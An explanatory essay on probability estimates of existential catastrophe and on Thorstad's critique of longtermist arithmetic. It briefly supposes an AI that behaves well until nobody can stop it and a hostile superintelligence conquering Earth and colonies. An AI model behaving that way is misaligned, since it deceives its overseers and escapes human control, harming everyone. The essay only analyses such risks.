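In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no time limit, drew on both methods and called the figure a subjective opinion. In 2009 he cited it alongside two other estimates. In his book, Leslie put the chance that humanity would die out within five centuries at 30 per cent, partly because of the doomsday argument. The astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century,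 though it could end without the species dying out. By 2013 Bostrom described estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the century as "fairly typical" of people who had examined the question.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. AI accounted for about 10 percentage points of that, engineered pandemics about 3, and nuclear war 0.1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports Ord's total as a probability of extinction, but his estimate also covers permanent collapse and lock-in.

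A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, followed in 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and some "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. It paid them to persuade one another as well as to forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The figures for a catastrophe were 20 and 9 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Under these definitions, a permanent world dictatorship that killed few people would count as neither.

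Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. The two groups were furthest apart on AI, and they also differed from Ord about which dangers matter most. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while Ord thought a pathogen was about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. How participants were recruited may explain some of the gap between the groups. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

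In October 2023 Katja Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The team asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the criticism that the survey was biased towards alarm. The survey team found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which is evidence against a badly skewed sample but does not rule one out.

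### The estimates of 2026

Several newer figures are available. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives the views of 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential security in February 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes the March figure from the forecasting site Metaculus, which publishes a running average of its users' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts and others in May and June. In September, a leading researcher at the AI company Anthropic gave a personal estimate, which CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Kauk (2026) put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

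| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Metaculus users | Extinction or near-extinction, any cause | By 2100 | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
| AI experts, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% |
| AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 10% |
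| Anthropic researcher | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Language models | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI | No limit | Median 10% |

These figures cannot simply be averaged, because they are answers to different questions. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Some writers also use "catastrophic" for much smaller events. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, where "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Civilisation recovered from the Covid-19 pandemic, which passed both thresholds.

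Estimates of the risk depend as much on who is asked as on the question. The safety leaders had mostly chosen their work because they thought the danger was serious, and one commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a certain outlook. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event on existential risk from AI gave an average estimate of about 50 per cent beforehand. Bostrom acknowledged the same problem in 2009, noting that scholars who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

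Leaving out everyone who studies the danger would not solve this problem. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, so their confidence that there is no danger may be poorly informed. But experts who learn more about the subject can still adopt the assumptions of the people who teach it.

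The language models' estimates varied much less than people's. The middle 90 per cent ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the AI researchers. Kauk warns against treating them as 241 independent opinions. The models learned from overlapping texts, which probably include the published surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like.

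### How the forecasters have done

The tournament included many short-range questions so that its organisers could later check whose judgment was better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025. Both the superforecasters and the experts had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

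Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 600,000, but the true figure was about 10,000. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that existing trends would continue. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to people's views on existential risk, so we cannot tell from these results which group to trust about 2100.

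Even so, the errors about AI are relevant to the superforecasters' low figures. Anyone who thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction because powerful AI was far off now has less reason to think so. The median expert on the 2026 panel thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. But some forecasters may have expected that even very capable AI would not kill everyone, and an AI winning a medal in mathematics is little evidence against that view.

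### What the human past can rule out

Nature has been trying to kill people for a long time. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, through volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and plagues. If natural hazards had a constant chance *p* of ending the species each year, the chance of lasting this long would be

*(1 − p)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰*

If the annual risk of natural extinction were 1 in 10,000, humanity would have had about a one in 500 million chance of surviving this long. For that chance to have been at least 5 per cent, the annual risk must be below about 1 in 67,000, or roughly 0.15 per cent a century. Studies of particular hazards suggest the risk is lower still. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that an object at least a kilometre wide strikes the Earth about once in half a million years, and that one able to end human life would probably have to be 3 to 10 kilometres wide. Ord estimates the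 total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 for the century.

The same reasoning is nearly useless for new technologies. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If those weapons had a 3.7 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, humanity would still have had a 5 per cent chance of surviving this long, but would have only about a 2 per cent chance of lasting another century. Nobody has built superintelligence, so it has no survival record to use. The dangers from new technologies are not necessarily large, but the length of the human past cannot show that they are small. This is the main reason estimates of natural risk cluster near zero while estimates of technological risk vary so widely.

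Nobody can observe their own species' extinction, so anyone who does the calculation will find that their species has survived so far, however dangerous nature is. This survivorship effect seems to make the calculation worthless, and it also limits what the long record of evolution can show.

Bostrom suggests asking instead what kind of survivors we should expect to be. If natural disasters wiped out young species quickly, most observers might belong to species much younger than ours, so our species' age would still be evidence of safety. But this depends on which observers we should compare ourselves with, and in 2002 he thought there was no accepted way to decide. Some evidence avoids this problem, such as the number of craters on the Moon, because an impact there would have left human observers alive. The survivorship effect therefore weakens the argument from the human past more than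 it weakens the conclusion about asteroids.

### The Great Filter

A second indirect argument starts from the absence of aliens. Our galaxy contains billions of planets, and a civilisation able to settle other stars could have spread across it long ago, yet astronomers have found no sign of one. The steps from a lifeless planet to such a civilisation must therefore include at least one that almost never happens. Robin Hanson named this obstacle the Great Filter.

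Bostrom's candidates for a filter that humanity has already passed include the first self-copying molecules, the development of complex cells and the start of sexual reproduction. If the filter is still ahead, almost every civilisation that reaches roughly our level fails to go much further, perhaps because it discovers something that destroys it. Because of the survivorship effect, our existence does not show that the early steps were easy.

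Finding life that had arisen independently on another planet would therefore be bad news. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the filter is the origin of life, a 30 per cent chance that it is a later step in evolution and a 20 per cent chance that it lies ahead of us. If a probe found bacteria on Mars that had no common ancestor with life on Earth, the origin of life could hardly be the filter. The chance that the filter lies ahead would rise from 20 to 40 per cent, assuming the discovery was equally likely under the two remaining possibilities. Finding animals would be worse, because it would also rule out many of the later steps.

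Without such a discovery, Bostrom thinks the argument gives only "subtle hints". Biologists do not know how improbable the early steps were, so the filter may well lie entirely in the past. A filter ahead would not have to be extinction either, since civilisations might all prefer to stay at home. It is unlikely to be a superintelligence that kills its makers and then spreads through space, because astronomers might expect to see the results. The absence of visible civilisations is better evidence of disasters that leave nobody to travel through space.

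### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, which Leslie used to raise his estimate, draws a far more definite conclusion from far less. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that ordinary evidence gives the smaller total a 5 per cent chance. If you treat yourself as a random member of the whole series, being roughly the 100-billionth person is a thousand times as likely under the smaller total. The chance of the smaller total then rises to

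*(0.05 × 1,000) ÷ (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) ≈ 0.98*

The calculation did not take bombs, viruses or computers into account. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory, but that some of the conditions for applying it do not hold in our case, so using it to raise the estimate would be a mistake. In his book *Anthropic Bias*, published the same year, he traced the difficulty to the "reference class", the set of observers from which you are supposed to be a random draw. The argument needs a class that includes people at every stage of history, and he found no compelling reason to choose that class over others.

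The choice of reference class in the doomsday argument matters especially for a posthuman future. If the class excludes posthumans, the argument implies at most that there will be few more humans, which would be true if people soon became posthuman and flourished. It implies doom only if the class of people we might have been includes beings with minds very unlike ours.

### The simulation argument

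Bostrom's simulation argument concerns the posthuman stage directly. A posthuman civilisation could have enough computing power to run many detailed simulations of its ancestors, with conscious people in them. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that become posthuman, *q* the fraction of those that run such simulations, and *N* the average number each of these runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of all people with lives like ours who are simulated is

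*f = pqN ÷ (pqN + 1)*

If only 1 per cent of civilisations become posthuman, and only 1 per cent of those run simulations, but each of these runs a million, then *f* is about 99 per cent. With *N* so large, *f* can be small only if *p* or *q* is tiny. At least one of three things must therefore be true:

- almost no civilisation at our stage becomes posthuman;
- almost no posthuman civilisation runs many simulations of its ancestors;
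- almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation.

Anyone who is sure they are not living in a simulation has to accept one of the first two possibilities. Bostrom called this a pessimistic result because it rules out a future that many people hope for, in which humanity becomes posthuman and its members remain free and rich, with motives like ours. With so many people in such a society, some would presumably want to simulate their ancestors.

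The argument can't be used to estimate how likely failure is, because it provides no way to divide the probability among the three possibilities. The second could be good news if advanced civilisations avoid such simulations because running them would mean recreating wars and plagues with real victims. It could also be bad news if a tyrant forbids them or nobody left is interested in the past. The argument also depends on the assumption that a computer program could be conscious. Someone who rejects that assumption can reject the conclusion, but will also have to give up hope of surviving as an upload.

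### Whether such figures can guide policy

Many critics think probabilities of this kind are too poorly grounded to use. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure such as 10 per cent sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Details also get lost easily, as when Shendruk's article changes the Anthropic researcher's "within the next decade" to "by 2030". Some warnings don't use numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. This wording avoids false precision, but readers could take "meaningful" to mean 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

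A survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament gives the critics stronger support. When people stated the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in X"), their estimates were about a million times lower than when they gave percentages. Such a large gap suggests that the answers did not reflect settled beliefs. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

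Stories may distort judgment too. Bostrom points out that films show heroes defeating robots much more often than everyone dying without warning, so people may find the first outcome more realistic because it is more familiar. He would correct for this by giving more weight to disasters that would make dull stories. How large the correction should be is unclear, and he found the research ambiguous on whether people generally overestimate or underestimate risks.

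An exact calculation can also mislead. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction if it does, the overall risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Bostrom concludes that a risk estimate has to include uncertainty about the analysis behind it. The example also supports the critics, because the chance of a mistake, which now matters most, is itself a guess.

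The usual reply is that people have to rely on such guesses. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz had called predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future, which they thought depended on knowledge, learning from experience, attention to the present and resilient institutions. In 2009 Bostrom answered that each of these involves prediction. Experience helps only if its lessons will still apply, and nobody can judge whether an institution is resilient without some idea of the shocks it will face.

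A decision about whether to reduce a risk can imply an estimate of its probability. Suppose a $10 billion programme would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people alive, and a government normally pays up to $1 million to save a life. If the government rejects the programme on grounds of cost, it is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 80,000, even if its officials say that nobody can know the probability.

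This reply shows that declining to estimate a risk is not a neutral choice, but it does not make anyone's estimate reliable. The government might also have rejected the programme because it doubted the programme would work. How precise the figures need to be depends on the decision. Testing AI systems before release could be justified whether the danger is 1 per cent or 25 per cent. Giving up a very useful technology for decades might be justified at 25 per cent but not at 1, and the existing estimates are too far apart to settle that choice.

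## Why the transition is said to deserve priority

Money and effort spent on making the transition safe could go instead to malaria, poverty or climate change. The argument for putting the transition first has five premises:

1. The future at stake is vast.
2. Most existential risk lies in the transition, and the level will be much lower afterwards.
3. People cannot learn to manage existential catastrophes by trial and error.
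4. Action now can change the odds.
5. People do too little of this work, because it benefits everyone whether or not they pay, and most of those who would benefit are not yet born.

Bostrom gave versions of all five claims in his 2002 and 2013 papers. Other philosophers have since built on them to defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. The claim that risk will fall gets less attention than the claim that the future is vast, but without it, the vastness of the future gives us much less reason to prioritize the transition.

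### The size of the future

In 1984 Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion. In 2013 Bostrom put numbers on what the second war would destroy:

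| Assumption | Future lives, at least |
|---|---|
| A billion people live on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological humans settle the reachable universe | 10³² |
| Minds running on computers settle it | 10⁵² |

He drew a famous conclusion from the smallest figure. A millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so cutting existential risk by that much would be worth

*10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸*

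or a hundred million lives. Even if the largest figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom gives this gain as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is ten billion times too low on his own figures. It says something about the argument that an error of that size makes no difference to it.)

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. They also test their argument on a figure of 10¹⁴, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches this lower figure by assuming a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity survives for a billion years, with ten billion lives per century.

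These numbers matter only if lives in the distant future count. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, hold that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. But some economists and a few philosophers give later benefits less weight simply because they are later. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, someone living in 1026 could have counted one death in their own time as heavily as about 21,000 deaths in ours, which is hard to accept.

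A more serious objection comes from population ethics. Many people think it is good to make existing people happier but neutral to create new happy people, and on that view lives that never begin are no loss. According to Southan's (2022) *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, Greaves and MacAskill reply that longtermists can instead try to improve the lives of whoever will exist. Preventing a permanent tyranny would do this but preventing extinction would not, so the reply saves only part of the argument.

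Even that part faces the non-identity problem. A change large enough to prevent a world tyranny would also change who met whom and which children they had. The people of the free future would be different individuals from those who would have lived under the tyranny, so the change would make none of them better off. Someone who thinks extinction does not harm the people it prevents from existing may also have to say that the tyranny would not harm the people born under it. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the strict view, which would also permit us to leave our descendants a ruined world as long as we changed who they were.

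Other moral views give weight to humanity's future without counting lives. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe some loyalty to that future as a vast shared project, which includes the search for knowledge and a more just society. People might also have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. These are reasons to prevent extinction, but they don't grow stronger in proportion to the number of possible future lives, which could be 10³⁶ times larger if minds can run on computers.

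### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that every future life counts, but objects to the arithmetic. His first objection is that the reduction in risk Bostrom describes as tiny is actually large. To live all 10¹⁶ lives, humanity must survive ten million centuries in a row. If the risk is constant, it must be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long. Many longtermists put the risk in this century at 15 to 20 per cent, about 100,000 times higher. People alive today may be able to reduce the risk in this century, but they have little control over it in the next ten million centuries.

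The second mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning all the dangers that a given action leaves in place. A person saved from one catastrophe may die in the next. Thorstad recalculates the expected number of future lives for several levels of risk per century:

| Scenario | Original estimate | Risk of 20% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, as Bostrom describes it | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
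| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

The figures in the bottom two rows are still enormous only because the calculation generously spreads the settlers evenly over time, as if they had filled the galaxy from the first century. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity would almost certainly die out long before it filled the galaxy. On the top row, averting extinction in this century would save a billion lives now and an expected four billion later, so reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would be worth 50 lives instead of a hundred million.

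The correction also changes practical estimates. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated that a $250 billion programme against engineered and natural pandemics would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved, on one of their models. With a background risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the programme reduces the danger only in this century, it is $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best health charities is about $100.

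His third correction is to the large estimates' assumption that people will fill whatever space they have. Birth rates have been falling almost everywhere, and the average woman now has about 2.3 children, compared with more than five in 1965. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. A millionth of a percentage point of 30 billion is 300 lives.

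Space settlement would strengthen the case for spending on survival less than it seems. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending on survival beats spending on health as long as the risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent a century. If each colony instead takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone wants to leave, as Thorstad supposes, the risk must be below about 0.15 per cent a century.

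Projections of birth rates describe people who bear and raise children, so they are a poor guide to the growth of minds that can copy themselves. Thorstad notes that a digital population designed to expand would be much more likely to approach the limits of its resources. The largest estimates of future population therefore describe a future that is already posthuman. Without the transition, the future might hold only a few times as many people as are alive now.

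### If the danger never passes

A companion paper by Thorstad, *High risk, low reward* (2023), shows how much depends on what happens to risk later. Its simplest model, which comes from Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, a chance of (1 − *r*)² of surviving the next as well, and so on. The expected value of the future is

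*V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r*

At a risk of 20 per cent the future is worth only four centuries, and at 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth this century plus the expected future after it, which is *v* + *V*, or *v* ÷ *r*. So the action gains

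*fr × v ÷ r = fv*

and the risk cancels out. Halving a risk of 20 per cent gains half a century, and so does halving a risk of 2 per cent. The higher the risk, the more there is to remove, but the less there is to save. Even an action that made this century perfectly safe would gain only one century's worth of value.

That is a large benefit, but nothing like 10¹⁶ lives. Several changes to the model that might seem to help turn out not to help much:

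- Removing one percentage point of risk gains half a century if the risk is 2 per cent, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20 per cent.
- An action that cut the risk by a tenth in every century, forever, would gain about 0.56 of a century at a risk of 20 per cent.
- If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, a tenth off this century's risk gains 4.5 times the value of the present century at a risk of 20 per cent, and about 50,000 times at 0.2 per cent.

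If the risk stays constant, people who think the world is already fairly safe have the most reason to consider survival overwhelmingly important. Campaigners who stress how dangerous the world is may weaken their own case, unless they can also argue that the danger will pass.

### If it does pass

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils". In his view, technology gives a young civilisation the means to destroy itself before it learns to control them. Some civilisations perish, and those that survive this period are then fairly safe.

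To model this, let the risk be *r* for *N* centuries and then fall permanently to a lower level *s*. A cut of *f* in this century's risk now gains

*fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s) ÷ s*

The first part is what the action gains during the dangerous period, and can never exceed *v*. The second part is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. For a tenth off a risk of 20 per cent, the gain in centuries is:

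| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fall) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 3 |

The case for giving the transition priority requires existential risk to fall steeply and soon. Someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a single weekend should do almost anything to lower that risk. If the same daily risk lasted all year, they would be nearly certain to die whatever they did this weekend, and might do better to spend the weekend enjoying themselves.

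Bostrom's original figure of a hundred million lives holds if the danger ends with this century and the later risk is about one in ten million per century. Removing 10⁻⁸ of risk then gains 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 10⁸ lives. His figure is therefore correct if civilisation becomes almost perfectly safe after the transition, but two million times too high if it stays as dangerous as many longtermists think it is now.

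### Small chances of an enormous future

Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that survival can have enormous expected value even if no one is confident that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that near-perfect safety is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that people who escape one catastrophe will then last long enough to reach it. The expected value of survival is then a hundredth of what it would be if safety were certain, a reduction that hardly matters when the original value is a number like 10⁵².

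The same reasoning works in Thorstad's model. In the hopeful case, the risk drops to one in ten million per century after this one. If that case has a 1 per cent chance, and a constant risk of 20 per cent per century has a 99 per cent chance, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains about 2,000 centuries in expectation, nearly all of them from the hopeful case. The gain would fall to a single century if the chance of the hopeful case were about 1 in 200,000.

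*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point with less extreme numbers. An official British review of climate economics assumed a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this figure at least ten times too high. Humanity has an average of 1,000 years left if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, and 10,000 if it is 0.01 per cent. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years. The reply also quotes the researcher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

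This is a good answer to arguments that depend on one constant rate of risk, but a commenter on the Bentham's Bulldog essay pointed out a drawback. The original warning was that dangerous technology threatens a great many future people. The new version adds that the same technology, if used well, might remove every other danger, and that people might then create enormous populations. Those who doubt that superintelligence is possible will find the new version much less persuasive.

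The argument also relies on multiplying small probabilities by huge values, which many people distrust. If a stranger offers to save 10⁵² lives in return for your wallet, and has one chance in 10⁴⁰ of telling the truth, the expected gain is a trillion lives, yet hardly anyone would hand over the wallet. Arepo, commenting on the same essay, notes that in practice larger promises are usually less likely to be kept. Bentham's Bulldog had already argued in the essay that this justifies refusing only if the probability shrinks as fast as the promise grows, and that any doubt about whether it does makes the expected value enormous again.

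The essay also suggests that the future has a chance of containing infinite value. Arepo convincingly objects that if any chance of infinite value makes an action infinitely good in expectation, then every action is infinitely good, because doing something else still leaves some chance of it. Priorities can then no longer be compared by their expected value.

Greaves and MacAskill use their figure of 10¹⁴ partly so that their case won't depend on remote possibilities. One donor's chance of preventing extinction is minute, but a large public programme's may not be. People fasten their seat belts on short journeys to guard against much smaller risks. The distrust is most reasonable when the safe future is itself improbable, so it matters how probable that future is.

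### Reasons to expect a fall in risk

Bostrom expects a technologically mature civilisation to be fairly safe, but *High risk, low reward* examines some of the routes to safety and finds them inadequate.

Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimates the existential risk from natural disasters this century at 1 in 10,000, and the total risk at 1 in 6. Eliminating the natural risk would lower the total from 16.67 to 16.66 per cent. A hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth could probably conquer a colony on Mars without much difficulty. Colonies around other stars would be safer, since any attack would take years to arrive, but Thorstad thinks it will be many millennia before they exist. Some writers also argue that space settlement could cause wars.

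"Many millennia" may be too pessimistic. If MacAskill is right about how few resources an advanced civilisation would need to launch probes, those moving at close to the speed of light could reach dozens of star systems within a few decades. However, a civilisation able to build them would already have come through most of the transition, so settlement might explain why it stayed safe afterwards but not how it survived until then.

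Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad asks how much difference this could make, using unity as an example. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people bears a twentieth of the loss from a global catastrophe. A united world would bear all of it, and so would have 20 times as much reason to prevent it. The argument requires risk to fall by far more than a factor of 20. The comparison is rough, because greater concern need not reduce risk in proportion, and unity would also end arms races, which cause some of the danger. But nobody has shown that unity would make the world thousands of times safer.

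An economic argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. They should therefore spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his 2020 model, the level of risk at any time is

*δ = k × Cᵃ ÷ Hᵇ*

where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety, and *k*, *a* and *b* are constants. If *a* and *b* are both 1, doubling consumption while quadrupling safety halves the risk. Under a range of conditions, a society that divided its workers and scientists in the best way would make the danger rise at first and then fall towards zero.

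Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but sees several problems. Most of the feared dangers come from new technology, not from consumption. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a device able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. The result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but most people who worry about existential risk complain that they don't.

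Thorstad's paper leaves aside the possibility that artificial intelligence will end the danger, because the issue is too large to settle there. This gap is important because the simple model treats every danger as a state risk, one that accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep their arsenals. Superintelligence may be closer to a transition risk, which people face once, in passing from one condition to another. If that transition went well, a benign singleton might also neutralise the other threats.

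The second step matters more than the first. On Ord's figures, AI accounts for about 10 of the 16.7 percentage points of existential risk this century. If the danger from AI disappeared after a century and the other risks stayed at 6.7 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add only a quarter of a century to humanity's expected future. The gain would be vast only if AI also protected us from engineered diseases, wars and whatever people invent next, for a very long time and without becoming a tyranny.

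New inventions are the main reason to doubt that existential risk would fall. If today's technology has made the world dangerous, later technology might make it more so. Bostrom answers that a mature civilisation would have few dangerous discoveries left to make. But the dangerous technologies it had already discovered would stay dangerous unless it had defences against them. A few dangers, such as hostile aliens, might also be beyond any civilisation's control.

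Protective AI looks like the most credible route to a steep and early fall in risk, though also the most speculative. Reasonable people could give it a chance of 1 per cent or 50 per cent, and either would make the transition very important to someone who accepts the arithmetic. If risk does fall, the size of the present danger matters again, since halving a risk of 20 per cent then gains about ten times as much as halving one of 2 per cent. That is why *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) can argue that doubts about the danger from AI would make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

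### Failure without lessons

People learned to build safer ships, reactors and hospitals largely from accidents. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that our institutions, moral norms and even our sense of fear developed in response to disasters that survivors could study. People must get their precautions against an existential catastrophe right the first time, which is a strong reason to start on them before any harm is visible.

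A final failure allows no second attempt, but people may have many chances to learn and correct course before it happens. The clearest exception is a machine that behaves well until nobody can stop it. Other dangers give more warning. The altered mousepox virus taught researchers about dangerous viruses without harming people, and faults in weak AI systems may teach engineers something about strong ones. A slow loss of human influence would leave decades to notice and respond.

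The lack of feedback also makes success harder, because nobody can check whether a precaution works against a catastrophe that nobody can observe. Bostrom acknowledged in 2013 that imperfect institutions could do harm by trying to reduce existential risk. Leaders might use speculative dangers to justify wars, oppressive security services or limits on liberty, which could easily increase existential risk. He suggested, half seriously, that people should worry less about small risks as they worry more about existential ones, to keep the total amount of fear about the same.

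### Whether anyone can change the odds

Most effects of our actions fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves and MacAskill look for lasting effects in "persistent states", conditions the world would probably stay in for a very long time once it entered them. Extinction is the obvious example, and rule by a superintelligence might be another. An action that makes a better persistent state more likely will have lasting effects even if people forget the action.

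They compare some candidates with bed nets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000. Their estimates of the lives that $100 would save are:

| Use of the money | If 10¹⁴ lives are to come | If 10²⁴ lives are to come |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 million |
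| AI safety research and policy | 100 | 1 trillion |

The asteroid row has the strongest evidence. By 2012, a NASA survey costing $71 million had found over 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which shows that telescopes can find them. But the survey used up the best opportunities, and further searching is poor value for money on the lower population figure.

The AI row depends on judgement. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove 1 per cent of that risk. The spending would then lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, or one in a trillion for each $100. They mean both assumptions to be cautious, but have no record of success against which to check the second. They wrote in 2021, when the work was extremely neglected, and the cheapest opportunities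 may since have gone.

Thorstad's correction greatly reduces the AI figure but still leaves a case for some work on AI. With ten billion lives a century and a constant risk of 20 per cent, averting extinction now would save an expected 50 billion lives. Spending $100 on this work would then save 0.05 of a life instead of 100, which is still twice what the same money would save if spent on bed nets. So some work on AI can be justified even if the future remains dangerous, but the case for treating it as millions of times more important than anything else depends on a safe future.

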